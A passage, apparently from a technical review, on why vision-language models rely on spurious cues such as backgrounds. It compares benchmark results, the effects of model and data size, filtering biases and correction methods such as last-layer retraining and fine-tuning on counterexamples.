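| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 19.2% | 21.8% | 11.5% | 18.1% | 25.5% |
| Grok 4 | 16.2% | 11.0% | 24.1% | 13.2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | 14.3% | 13.7% | 12.8% | 17.0% |
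| Adults | 94.1% | 92.3% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 97.8% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models in this table. Scores already differed widely between models released within months of each other, which suggests that the weakness is not permanent. On a task that involves tracing lines through crossings, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 83.3% and several other models scored zero.

Chen and colleagues blame what they call a verbalization bottleneck, in which a model turns the picture into something like language before reasoning about it and loses whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. One of their experiments fits this account. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 1,400 similar puzzles by rewarding correct answers, which encourages longer reasoning in words. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines, which is hard to do in words,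 fell from 10.8% to 9.6%.

Another experiment gives little support to the idea that words are the obstacle. If they were, models that draw their answers should do better at mazes, but all three image generators tested scored zero. This doesn't refute the idea, because drawing a whole route is harder than naming its end, and the generators were different models from those that answered in words.

BabyVision also doesn't show whether the encoder loses the line or the language model fails to follow a line that the encoder preserved. Training classifiers on the encoder's vectors, as Vo and colleagues did with legs, would help to distinguish these cases. A perceptual weakness may still come from the training pairs. Training an encoder to match pictures with captions does little to make it preserve the course of each line in a tangle if the captions are only "a maze".

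### Whether contrastive training favours misleading cues

The training objective is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, also proved that a contrastive model can learn to rely on a background that almost always accompanies a class and fills a large part of the image. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2024), however, Xue, Joshi and colleagues proved that contrastive training can keep a common cue from crowding out the features that define a class. In their analysis, those features vary more from image to image than the cue does, and the captions describe that variation.

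A toy model shows why these assumptions matter. Let $u$ measure an animal's shape, with an average of +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and let $v$ measure the background, with an average of +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Around these averages, shape has variance $\sigma_u^2$ and background has variance $\sigma_v^2$. The correlation between animal and background is $\rho$, which is 1 if cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose that captions record both features exactly. With linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, training weights the features by how strongly images and captions vary together. If the text for each class is its average caption, the model's preference for "cow" over "camel" is proportional to

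$$(1+\sigma_u^2+\rho^2)\,u+\rho\,(2+\sigma_v^2)\,v$$

When $\rho=1$, an average cow on sand ($u=1$, $v=-1$) gets a score of $\sigma_u^2-\sigma_v^2$, so the model classifies it as a cow only if shape varies more than background. The table compares this model with the best possible classifier trained on labels from the same data. That classifier gives more weight to whichever feature varies less.

| Cows on sand recognised | Contrastive model | Classifier trained on labels |
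|---|---|---|
| Shape varies more ($\sigma_u^2=1$, $\sigma_v^2=0.1$) | 62% | 0.3% |
| Background varies more ($\sigma_u^2=0.1$, $\sigma_v^2=1$) | 38% | 99.7% |

In the first row, the contrastive model is far more robust than the classifier but still gets 38% of the cows on sand wrong. Contrastive training can therefore learn spurious cues and still resist them better than training on labels does. In the second row, the classifier is more robust.

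Captions also matter. If they name only the animal, the two features get equal weight when $\rho=1$, and the contrastive model recognises half the cows on sand in either case. Many web captions are nearly this sparse. Xue and colleagues likewise found that richer captions make contrastive models more robust.

If animal and background are unrelated in the training data, $\rho$ is 0 and the background gets no weight. So in the toy model, the objective affects how much a correlation misleads the model, but the correlation must come from the data. Real encoders are not linear, so the percentages illustrate the argument and don't predict how CLIP would perform on cows.

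### What only retraining can show

The checks on a finished model can make an explanation less likely, but they can't establish that the training data caused a failure. A model may fail on three-legged parrots for some other reason, even if its training data contains none. To show that the data caused the failure, researchers have to change the data and train again with the same model, training code and number of examples. The experiment that replaced photographs with drawings tested a change of style this way.

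For the belief that parrots have two legs, such an experiment would also need to separate the effects of text and images. Researchers could invent an animal and train four models, with its usual number of legs given in text, in pictures, in both or in neither. If only the models that had read about the animal gave the usual number for a picture altered to show a different number, the belief would come from text. Each version would need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

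Further training of a finished model is cheaper, but an improvement doesn't show that gaps in the original data caused the poor performance. Training on the 1,400 puzzles raised Qwen3-VL-8B's BabyVision score, but its original data may not have been short of puzzles in a way that kept the score low. The extra training may have taught the model to make better use of what its encoder already captured.

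Few people can retrain a large model. Outsiders can't retrain Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, whose training data is private, and the developers of Gemma and Qwen publish weights but not the full training data. Researchers have to work with smaller models and public data, and argue that the results carry over. Until someone has done that for a particular failure, a careful report can say that the data probably contributed and list which other causes the checks made unlikely. Asadi and colleagues call their own explanation of why models describe absent images "inferential" until controlled training experiments test it.

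## Choosing pretraining data: size, filtering and commissioned captions

If a failure comes from the training pairs, a developer who can retrain the model can spend the budget in four main ways: a larger model, more pairs, a stricter filter, or captions written by people for training. Someone picking a finished model faces much the same choice, because public models differ in size, data and filtering. The research on size is contradictory, and the best-known comparison of filtered and unfiltered data probably doesn't compare what it appears to.

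### Model size and data size in 194 public models

Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 contrastive models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was ordinary ImageNet classification. The second used CelebA portraits, where the model decides whether a person is blonde and the spurious cue is gender. The third used UrbanCars, a set of composite images that show a car on an urban or rural background next to a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The model has to tell urban cars (compact, sports, sedan) from country ones (truck, jeep, pickup), and the spurious cues are the background and the second object. When a pickup appears on a city street beside a traffic light, both cues suggest the wrong answer.

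The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that ranking the models or datasets by size gives the same order as ranking them by score, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The scores for CelebA and UrbanCars are worst-group accuracies.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

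ImageNet accuracy also predicts UrbanCars scores poorly. The correlation between them is 0.27, and two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

Large models are often trained on better data, so the team also compared models that differ only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. On CelebA it scored 0.6 points lower on average. On UrbanCars it scored 4.2 points lower on average, doing better in 12 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one.

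That loss of 4.2 points is weak evidence that size does harm. The changes range from −48 to +35 points, so an average of 26 of them could easily be this far from zero by chance. The comparisons also overlap (one set of four models supplies six of them). Splitting the published figures by model family is more informative.

| Family | Comparisons | Better | Worse | Average change on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
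| SigLIP and SigLIP2 (Google) | 9 | 2 | 7 | −14.9 |
| All others | 17 | 10 | 6 | +1.5 |

The average drop comes entirely from Google's two families, which share a training set, WebLI, and a training loss that differs from CLIP's. Among the other models, larger ones did slightly better.

Swings of 30 or 40 points between similar models also suggest that the score measures something besides the cues. UrbanCars has only two answers, and worst-group accuracy is sensitive to any general leaning towards one of them. A model might get 75% right in the hardest group of each car type. If its prompts then tripled the odds of the answer "country", it would get 90% of the hardest country cars right and 50% of the hardest urban ones. Its worst-group accuracy would drop by 25 points, even though the background mattered no more than before. Some of the prompts were odd phrases, such as "a photo of a truck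 car". Replacing them with ImageNet's 80 phrasings raised the correlation with model size from 0.05 to 0.19.

The evidence for data size is stronger, but the 24 datasets also differ in source and filter. The closest to a controlled comparison of size is CommonPool, whose smaller versions are random samples of the larger ones. Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2% with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with about a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The last increase in size raised ImageNet accuracy by 20.7 points but did not improve UrbanCars accuracy. This comparison is still imperfect, because Gadre and colleagues specified larger models and longer training for the larger pools.

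### Why CounterAnimal gives a different answer

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with CounterAnimal, their dataset of animals photographed on usual and unusual backgrounds. They found that larger models lose less accuracy on the unusual backgrounds, and that more data alone doesn't help. The last column below, calculated from their accuracies, shows the factor by which the odds of a correct answer fall on the unusual background.

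| Training data and model | Usual | Unusual | Drop (points) | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/16 | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.5 |
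| DataComp-1B, ViT-B/16 | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| DataComp-1B, ViT-L/14 | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 2.1 |
| DFN-2B, ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| DFN-2B, ViT-L/14 | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | 2.4 |

The drop nearly halves from the smallest LAION-2B model here to the largest, but the effect on the odds hardly changes. The odds change by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 for all 17 models in the published table that do not use ViT-B/32, the architecture used to choose the photographs, whatever their size or training data. The drop therefore shrinks mostly because the same change in odds adds fewer errors when a model makes few to begin with. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, but that measure depends on the fitted line. A user may not care why the drop shrinks, since the largest model's accuracy on animals against unusual backgrounds is still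 24 percentage points higher than the smallest model's.

The finding about data comes from a few comparisons between datasets of different origin. Models trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs had smaller drops than those trained on LAION-2B's two billion, but OpenAI selected its pairs differently. Within LAION, increasing the data from 400 million to 2 billion pairs reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues left LAION-400M out of their comparison because a model trained on it was used to choose the photographs, which could make the drops for LAION-400M models look too large.

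Several differences between the tests could explain the conflict over model size. CounterAnimal has a thousand possible answers, and many errors confuse similar animals, which larger models do less often. UrbanCars requires coarser distinctions, such as telling a sedan from a pickup. CounterAnimal also used a small model's errors to decide which backgrounds count as unusual, and a much larger model may not make the same errors. UrbanCars didn't select backgrounds this way, but its pasted cars and objects may look odd to any model.

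The kind of cue probably matters most. In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the car and 0.49 when only the background conflicted. It fell to 0.25 when only the second object conflicted and 0.16 when both did. CounterAnimal tests only backgrounds, and on backgrounds the two tests agree fairly well. All four UrbanCars correlations are positive, so they are not evidence that larger models get worse when the cues mislead, though Sarridis and colleagues may be right to infer that larger models are better at exploiting context.

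For data size, the same four correlations lie between 0.50 and 0.61. More data seems to make models better at recognising cars in general. If it taught them to disregard cues, we would expect it to help most where the cues conflict. A developer who knows of a cue should therefore not rely on either kind of growth to remove it, and a buyer should test each candidate model on that cue.

### How filters choose pairs

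The standard method is CLIP filtering, which keeps image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scores above a threshold, as LAION did. For DataComp-1B, Gadre and colleagues added a second filter that favours images similar to ImageNet's.

DataComp compared datasets using the same amount of training compute, so smaller datasets were repeated several times while the largest was used once. At the largest scale, every model was trained on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, which is about nine passes through the 1.4 billion pairs in the filtered dataset, DataComp-1B. Repeating the filtered pairs gave better ordinary accuracy than training once on the whole pool, with 79.2% on ImageNet compared with 72.3%.

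Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet was unrelated to how well it filtered image-text pairs. A model 30 points less accurate than OpenAI's could select equally good data. A filter's performance depended instead on its own training data. The team started with 10 million fairly clean pairs and replaced more and more of them with unfiltered web pairs. The filter's ImageNet accuracy declined gradually, but its usefulness as a filter fell sharply after even a small replacement. A likely reason is that a model trained on mismatched pairs learns to accept them.

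Their best filter works as follows.

1. Start from OpenAI's small CLIP model and train it on 357 million pairs whose captions people have checked.
2. Fine-tune it on ImageNet and on two sets of photographs with commissioned captions, COCO and Flickr30k.
3. Score all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool and keep the top 15%.

The result is DFN-2B. A ViT-L/14 trained on it reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points more than with DataComp-1B.

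The second step, fine-tuning the filter, can steer the selected data towards a particular test. In a smaller-scale trial, it raised the ImageNet accuracy of the model trained on that data by 5.4 points, but the average over 38 tests by only 1.0. The checked pairs are private, so *Filter Like You Test* (2025) describes a reproduction with public data, in which the same kind of fine-tuning added 4.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on average. The *HyperCLIP* (2024) team went further. They first kept only English captions containing a word from ImageNet's longer list of 21,000 classes, then applied the DFN selection, which left about 100 million pairs. Such a rule removes most captions about anything that isn't on the list, so an auditor who finds that a concept is rare in a filtered corpus should check whether it was also rare before filtering.

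### Whether filtering weakens spurious cues

Sarridis and colleagues report that careful data selection improves worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. Models trained on DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a similarly sized dataset that the researchers describe as unfiltered. They attribute the gap to curation alone.

There are two problems with this. First, DFNDR-2B is "reinforced" as well as filtered, with outputs of other models, such as new captions, added to the selected pairs. Second, the reinforcement was done for MobileCLIP2, a family of models from the same team, so the architecture differs too. DFN-2B, which has the filter but not the reinforcement, averaged only 62.8%.

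CommonCrawl-2.5B has probably been filtered. A ViT-L/14 trained on it scored 77.9% on ImageNet, while the same architecture trained on the whole unfiltered CommonPool scored 72.3%. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a MetaCLIP model trained on 2.5 billion pairs. MetaCLIP datasets are curated, with OpenAI's limit on the number of pairs per search term. Sarridis and colleagues have no entry for that version of MetaCLIP, so its training set may well be the dataset they call CommonCrawl-2.5B. If it is, the 25-point gap is between two curated datasets.

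The other averages are inconclusive. DataComp-1B and the supposedly unfiltered CommonPool-1B tie at 62.0%, but the two groups contain very different models, with average ImageNet accuracies of 77.3% and 54.0%. Some models in the CommonPool groups may also have trained on filtered data, since the 12.8-billion group averages 74.7% on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for the unfiltered model. Two other curated datasets did badly, with averages of 47.5% for MetaCLIP-400M and 49.7% for MetaCLIP2-2.5B, both slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

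Comparing models with the same architecture removes some of these differences. These are the UrbanCars scores for the two small CLIP architectures, of which ViT-B/16 divides the image into smaller patches.

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | 29.6% | 51.2% |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% |
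| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% |

DataComp-1B is the best dataset with ViT-B/32 and the second worst with ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 result is suspect, though, because that model is also less accurate on ImageNet than the ViT-B/32, while for every other dataset the ViT-B/16 is more accurate. LAION-2B beats LAION-400M by 14 points with ViT-B/32 but by less than one point with ViT-B/16. If filtering has a consistent benefit here, it is too small to distinguish from noise.

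On CounterAnimal, models trained on DataComp-1B and DFN-2B had smaller accuracy drops than those trained on LAION-2B, but the change of background reduced their odds of a correct answer by nearly as much. LAION-2B was also filtered with CLIP, so this compares one filter with another. There is little reason to expect more from these filters, because they score each image-caption pair separately. A photograph of a cow on grass captioned "cow" scores highly even if the corpus already has a million such pairs and hardly any cows on sand. Removing a correlation requires looking at the whole collection, which MetaCLIP does for search terms but not for backgrounds.

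### What filters remove

Filtering can also create gaps in the data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied CLIP filtering to a sample of 12.8 million CommonPool pairs, kept the highest-scoring 30%, and compared the sample before and after filtering.

English made up 35.5% of the captions, and 48% of the English pairs passed the filter. This implies that only about 20% of the other pairs passed, and that English rose to about 57% of the filtered data. The gap is unsurprising because the CLIP model used for scoring was trained mainly on English. Pairs from websites in Western countries also passed more often than others. Among English captions alone, this difference was smaller but sometimes remained.

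Commercial software labelled the people in 11,000 single-face images. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Below age 20, images labelled female passed the filter more often than those labelled male, but the reverse was true above 20. Captions with words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" passed less often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where a group that is already scarce also passes less often.

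Software that guesses gender or age makes mistakes, and the team points out that the differences don't prove that the filter reacts to the people shown. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt-text. Either way, an auditor will find the same pairs missing from the corpus. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any website category, so a filtered corpus will contain a larger share of staged, professionally lit pictures, which may not closely resemble the ones users send.

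Hong and colleagues trained no models, but Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did in *No Filter*, which tested a language filter rather than a CLIP filter. They trained models on either only the English pairs from WebLI or pairs in all languages, with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion examples, and the team trained three of each kind to measure chance variation.

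| Test | English pairs only | All pairs, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Finding the caption for a COCO image | 59.3% | 54.0% |
| Landmarks around the world | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 50.0% |

The English model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto. It identified household objects correctly 29.9% of the time in homes with a monthly income below $200 and 62.4% of the time in the richest homes. Worldwide data narrowed that gap from 32.5 points to 27.4, so the English filter explains part of it. Most of the gap has other causes, perhaps that few web pictures in any language show poor households.

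The English filter appears to improve the model if developers test only on ImageNet and COCO. Pouget and colleagues recommend training on worldwide pairs first and finishing on English ones. When the last sixth of training used English pairs, a model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, as good as English-only training, and 45.9% on landmarks, keeping about two of the nearly six points that worldwide data had gained there. Mixing the two kinds of data equally throughout gave 69.7% and 48.3%, a better balance for most purposes, although it requires training from scratch. Worldwide data kept its advantage on landmarks and household objects when the team also removed the worst-matching 60% of pairs, using a scoring model trained on worldwide data. Quality filtering therefore doesn't have to exclude data from the rest of the world, provided the scoring model can handle captions in other languages.

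MetaCLIP 2 builds this idea into data selection by extending MetaCLIP's balancing of search terms from English captions to captions from the worldwide web. Sarridis and colleagues report that its largest model scored 79.9% on ImageNet, against 80.9% for a CommonCrawl-2.5B model of the same size and resolution, so the loss in ordinary accuracy can be small. It did better on CelebA (86.1% against 78.9%) and slightly worse on UrbanCars (52.0% against 55.6%). Broader coverage can fill gaps in the data, but there is no particular reason why it should stop a model from classifying a car by its surroundings.

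### When a larger dataset makes a bias worse

Some spurious correlations concern people. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used 597 portraits to test CLIP models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. The people in the portraits all wore the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression, and had stated their own race and gender. The models had to choose among eight labels, of which only the first is acceptable: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows how often the models chose "criminal" for men, first with the smaller training dataset and then with the larger.

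| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 99.5% → 79.6% | 98.1% → 51.0% | 89.3% → 33.3% | 88.9% → 9.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.0% → 49.5% | 84.1% → 38.5% | 62.6% → 26.9% | 41.8% → 9.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.4% → 77.4% | 1.9% → 71.2% | 8.1% → 61.3% | 0.0% → 28.9% |

With more data, the largest model, ViT-L/14, chose "criminal" far more often, while the two smaller ones chose it less often. The gap between Black and White men grew from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B/32 and from 4 to 16 in ViT-L/14, but shrank slightly in ViT-B/16, from 26 to 23. A model can therefore use the label less often overall and still treat groups more unequally, as ViT-B/32 did.

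In ViT-L/14, the average probability of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 points while that of "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. For White women, 56 points moved from "human being" to the two insulting labels. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels or wording could reverse the results, and that batch size and training time may have played a part. LAION-2B also had a lower similarity threshold than LAION-400M, so the datasets differ in more than size. The comparison does show that a developer who enlarges a dataset can't assume that an earlier bias test still applies, even if the model's architecture stays the same.

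### Captions written for the purpose

More web pairs or a better filter will not supply facts that people leave out of captions. To find out whether people would include them if asked, Kamath and colleagues gave paid annotators the same 100 COCO photographs with one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets. Those from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo (part of Molmo's training data) ask for the number and position of objects, while COCO's ask for neither. The team wrote the fourth set, which asks for all four kinds of information that captions tend to omit. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

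| Captions that mention | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | Kamath and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Numbers | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negations | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The photographs were the same, so the instructions must explain the large differences. The increases in negations and time relations are far too large to be chance. The rise in positions from 8 to 14 could be chance, and the new instructions produced fewer positions than PixMo's, perhaps because annotators with four requests gave each less attention. Simply asking for longer captions mostly produced more of what people already mentioned.

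Nobody has yet trained a large model on captions like these. LLaVA-1.5's gain in counting, reported earlier, came from an existing set of counting questions, TallyQA. Kamath and colleagues mixed 9,000 of its examples with 17,000 ordinary ones so that 39% of the mixture involved counting, matching the share their instructions had produced. Training on this mixture raised the model's score by 4.6 points from the 49.8% it had scored before any extra training. This makes it plausible that commissioned captions with numbers would help with counting, but the team didn't test negations, positions or time relations in this way.

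Cost limits how many captions can be commissioned. The annotators earned $15 an hour, so if each caption takes a minute, a million captions cost $250,000 in wages, and captioning all of DataComp-1B would cost $350 million. Commissioned captions are therefore more realistic for a later stage of training, or for a small part of the corpus identified in an audit.

More detailed captions also can't supply images that a corpus lacks, such as cows on sand. They might still weaken the model's reliance on grass as a cue, since a caption that mentions the grass helps the model treat grass and cow as separate things. Wang and colleagues tried something similar with artificial images in which each of nine kinds of object usually had a background of one particular colour. They fine-tuned CLIP with captions naming either the object alone or both the object and the background colour. Neither version was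 noticeably more robust than ordinary training on labels. Their captions followed a fixed template and the models had already been pretrained, so richer captions used from the start of pretraining might do better. For the farm's monitoring system, buying photographs of cattle on beaches is safer than relying on richer captions.

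## Correcting a model that is already trained

A developer who can't repeat the pretraining can still change the prompt, fit a new final layer or train the model further. None of these needs more than a few GPUs. Some raise accuracy on misleading images by 30 percentage points or more, but these repairs can also lower accuracy on ordinary images or make a model more dependent on another cue.

### Warning the model

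Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on SpuriVerse, their collection of 124 cues drawn from GPT-4o's errors. The direct prompt told the model to answer with only a letter. The step-by-step prompt asked it to reason first. The third prompt warned that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked the model to describe them and then answer without using them.

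| Model | Prompt | Anchors (original photographs) | Generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Direct | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Direct | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
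| | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

GPT-4o's gain of 26 points on the anchors exaggerates the prompt's effect. The anchors are photographs that GPT-4o previously got wrong, so any prompt that changes its answers will tend to raise its score. Llama and Qwen, whose errors were not used to choose the photographs, gained about 14 points. Even after its gain, GPT-4o scored 41.9%, which is barely better than guessing.

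On the generated images, the warning added 15 points for both GPT-4o and Qwen, and 23 for Llama. But Llama's starting score looks too low, because it scored 42.6% on the same images with a direct prompt in the study's main results. Measured from that score, the gain would be 10 points.

The warning changed accuracy on ordinary questions by at most 2 points. If it had simply made the model avoid the obvious answer, the model would have done worse on them. A warning is therefore worth trying first, though a similar one helped much less in CounterCount.

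### Naming the cue in the prompt

If the cue is known, the prompt can name it. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, did this with CLIP on Waterbirds and CelebA, and also tested language models on two text tasks. The tasks were spotting toxic comments, where the cue was mentions of groups such as Muslims, and deciding whether one sentence contradicts another, where the cue was words such as "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

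| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 59.4% | 77.7% | 59.3% | 76.5% |
| Told to ignore the cue | 61.4% | 86.7% | 52.8% | 78.0% |
| Standard training on the task | 70.7% | 54.8% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Asked about the cue itself | 90.6% | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.4% |

Setlur and colleagues conclude that under this kind of shift, zero-shot models are no better than models given standard training, but their figures are more mixed. Zero-shot models did worse on Waterbirds and slightly worse on toxic comments, but better on the other two tasks. Because they had no consistent advantage, it isn't safe to assume that web-scale training has removed the problem. Setlur and colleagues also found that larger models and more pretraining data didn't narrow the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, whereas a much larger comparison by Sarridis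 and colleagues in 2026 linked the size and curation of the training data to robustness.

Telling the model to ignore the cue raised accuracy by 9 points on CelebA and lowered it by 6 on toxic comments. One possible reason for this unpredictability with CLIP is that CLIP encodes the whole prompt as a single vector. Contrastive models are largely insensitive to words such as "not", so "ignore the water" may move the text vector closer to pictures of water. If the same phrase follows every class name, much of this effect cancels out, and the remainder is hard to predict.

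A simplified mathematical model in the same paper suggests a deeper obstacle. If nearly all waterbirds in the training data are on water, the words "waterbird" and "water" appear with nearly the same pictures, and the best text encoder gives them the same vector. The trained model then has to give the same answer to "Is this a waterbird?" and "Is the background water?" For a waterbird on land, one of those answers must be wrong, and in the simplified model it is the one about the bird.

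CLIP still partly separates the bird from the background. In every group, its accuracy is at least 59.4% on the bird and at least 90.6% on the background, so it must get both right in at least half the pictures where they conflict. A better-trained final layer could use this remaining separation.

Adding labelled examples to the prompt is no substitute for correcting the model itself. With 128 examples, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same on toxic comments and fell on sentence pairs. Examples that contain a spurious correlation can teach a model to rely on it.

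### Giving rare combinations more weight

The last row of the table is useful in practice because a model that can't ignore a cue can often still detect whether the cue is present, and older methods for correcting classifiers need that information.

They divide the training images into the groups used for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues, who built Waterbirds, used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the classifier $f$ to lower the loss $\ell$ on whichever group $g$ has the highest average loss:

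$$\min_f\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g\big]$$

A simpler version gives every group the same total weight. In the invented set of 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, each cow on sand would count 19 times as much as a cow on grass. If the camels are weighted the same way, this works like adding the missing photographs, and training favours the animal's shape over the background.

Two later methods need fewer labels or less training. Just Train Twice trains a first model without group labels, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong. It still needs group labels for a validation set. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, refits only the network's final layer on data with balanced groups. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compared the worst-group accuracies of all three methods on a network pretrained on ImageNet.

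| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% |

Last-layer retraining worked best, although it changes the least of the network. The network had evidently learned to represent the birds, and only its final layer gave the background too much weight. Retraining the last layer doesn't always work this well. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Retraining the last layer on pictures with randomised cues brought worst-group accuracy to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal vectors, like the one used to study leg counting, can help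 show beforehand whether retraining the last layer will be enough.

Setlur and colleagues adapted group DRO to multimodal models. CLIP first labels the background of every training image, and group DRO then trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors. On Waterbirds this gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.1%, close to the 93.2% reached with true background labels. Average accuracy fell from 98.8% with standard training to 94.3%, because the background is usually a helpful cue in that dataset. The user also needs labelled images for the task and loses zero-shot classification, since the classifier can predict only the classes it was trained on.

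They applied the method to the chest tubes that mislead classifiers of collapsed lungs. GPT-4V marked the tubes in 2,400 X-rays. Worst-group accuracy rose from 51.8% to 68.6%, and average accuracy hardly changed. But GPT-4V's labels also defined the test groups, so worst-group accuracy may not reflect errors caused by tubes that GPT-4V missed.

### Fine-tuning on counterexamples

Group methods suit a fixed list of classes and a known cue. For models that answer open-ended questions, developers can fine-tune on images where a cue suggests the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues did this with SpuriVerse, using 70% of the cues for training, 10% for choosing when to stop training and 20% for testing. Every test cue was therefore new to the model. They repeated the experiment with five different splits. The results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B were as follows.

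| Fine-tuning data | Held-out anchors | Held-out generated images with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 41.9% | 81.2% |
| Anchors | 45.6% | 45.1% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the cue | 78.4% | 75.6% | 67.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 38.2% | 79.8% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 64.6% | 74.5% |

The rise from 35.2% to 45.6% and the larger rise to 78.4% were both measured on real photographs with unseen cues. Each split had only 25 of these photographs, so the smaller gain amounts to two or three more correct answers per split. The larger gain is well beyond chance, but it may come more from the number of generated images, ten for every anchor, than from anything special about them.

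Generating 3,880 images, half of them without the cue, cost only about $310, and each fine-tuning run on them took about three hours on one graphics processor. People also had to check the images.

The 14-point loss is on ordinary questions from the same four sources as the anchors. Yang and colleagues suggest that models get part of their normal accuracy from shortcuts and lose it when training penalises shortcut use. Another possible explanation is that the cue suggests the wrong answer in every fine-tuning example, so a model can improve during fine-tuning by learning to avoid whichever option looks most natural.

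The scores after fine-tuning support this second explanation. Qwen scored 11 points higher on the anchors than on ordinary questions, and Llama 3.2 11B scored 23 points higher (80.0% against 56.8%). The anchors were hard enough that GPT-4o failed on them, so a model that had merely stopped using cues should not score higher on them than on ordinary questions.

Mixing in ordinary questions halved Qwen's loss and kept about two-thirds of its gain on the anchors. A more direct remedy would be to add pictures in which the same cues point to the right answer, such as umbrellas in the rain, so that training doesn't reward distrusting the cue either.

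### How far the correction carries over

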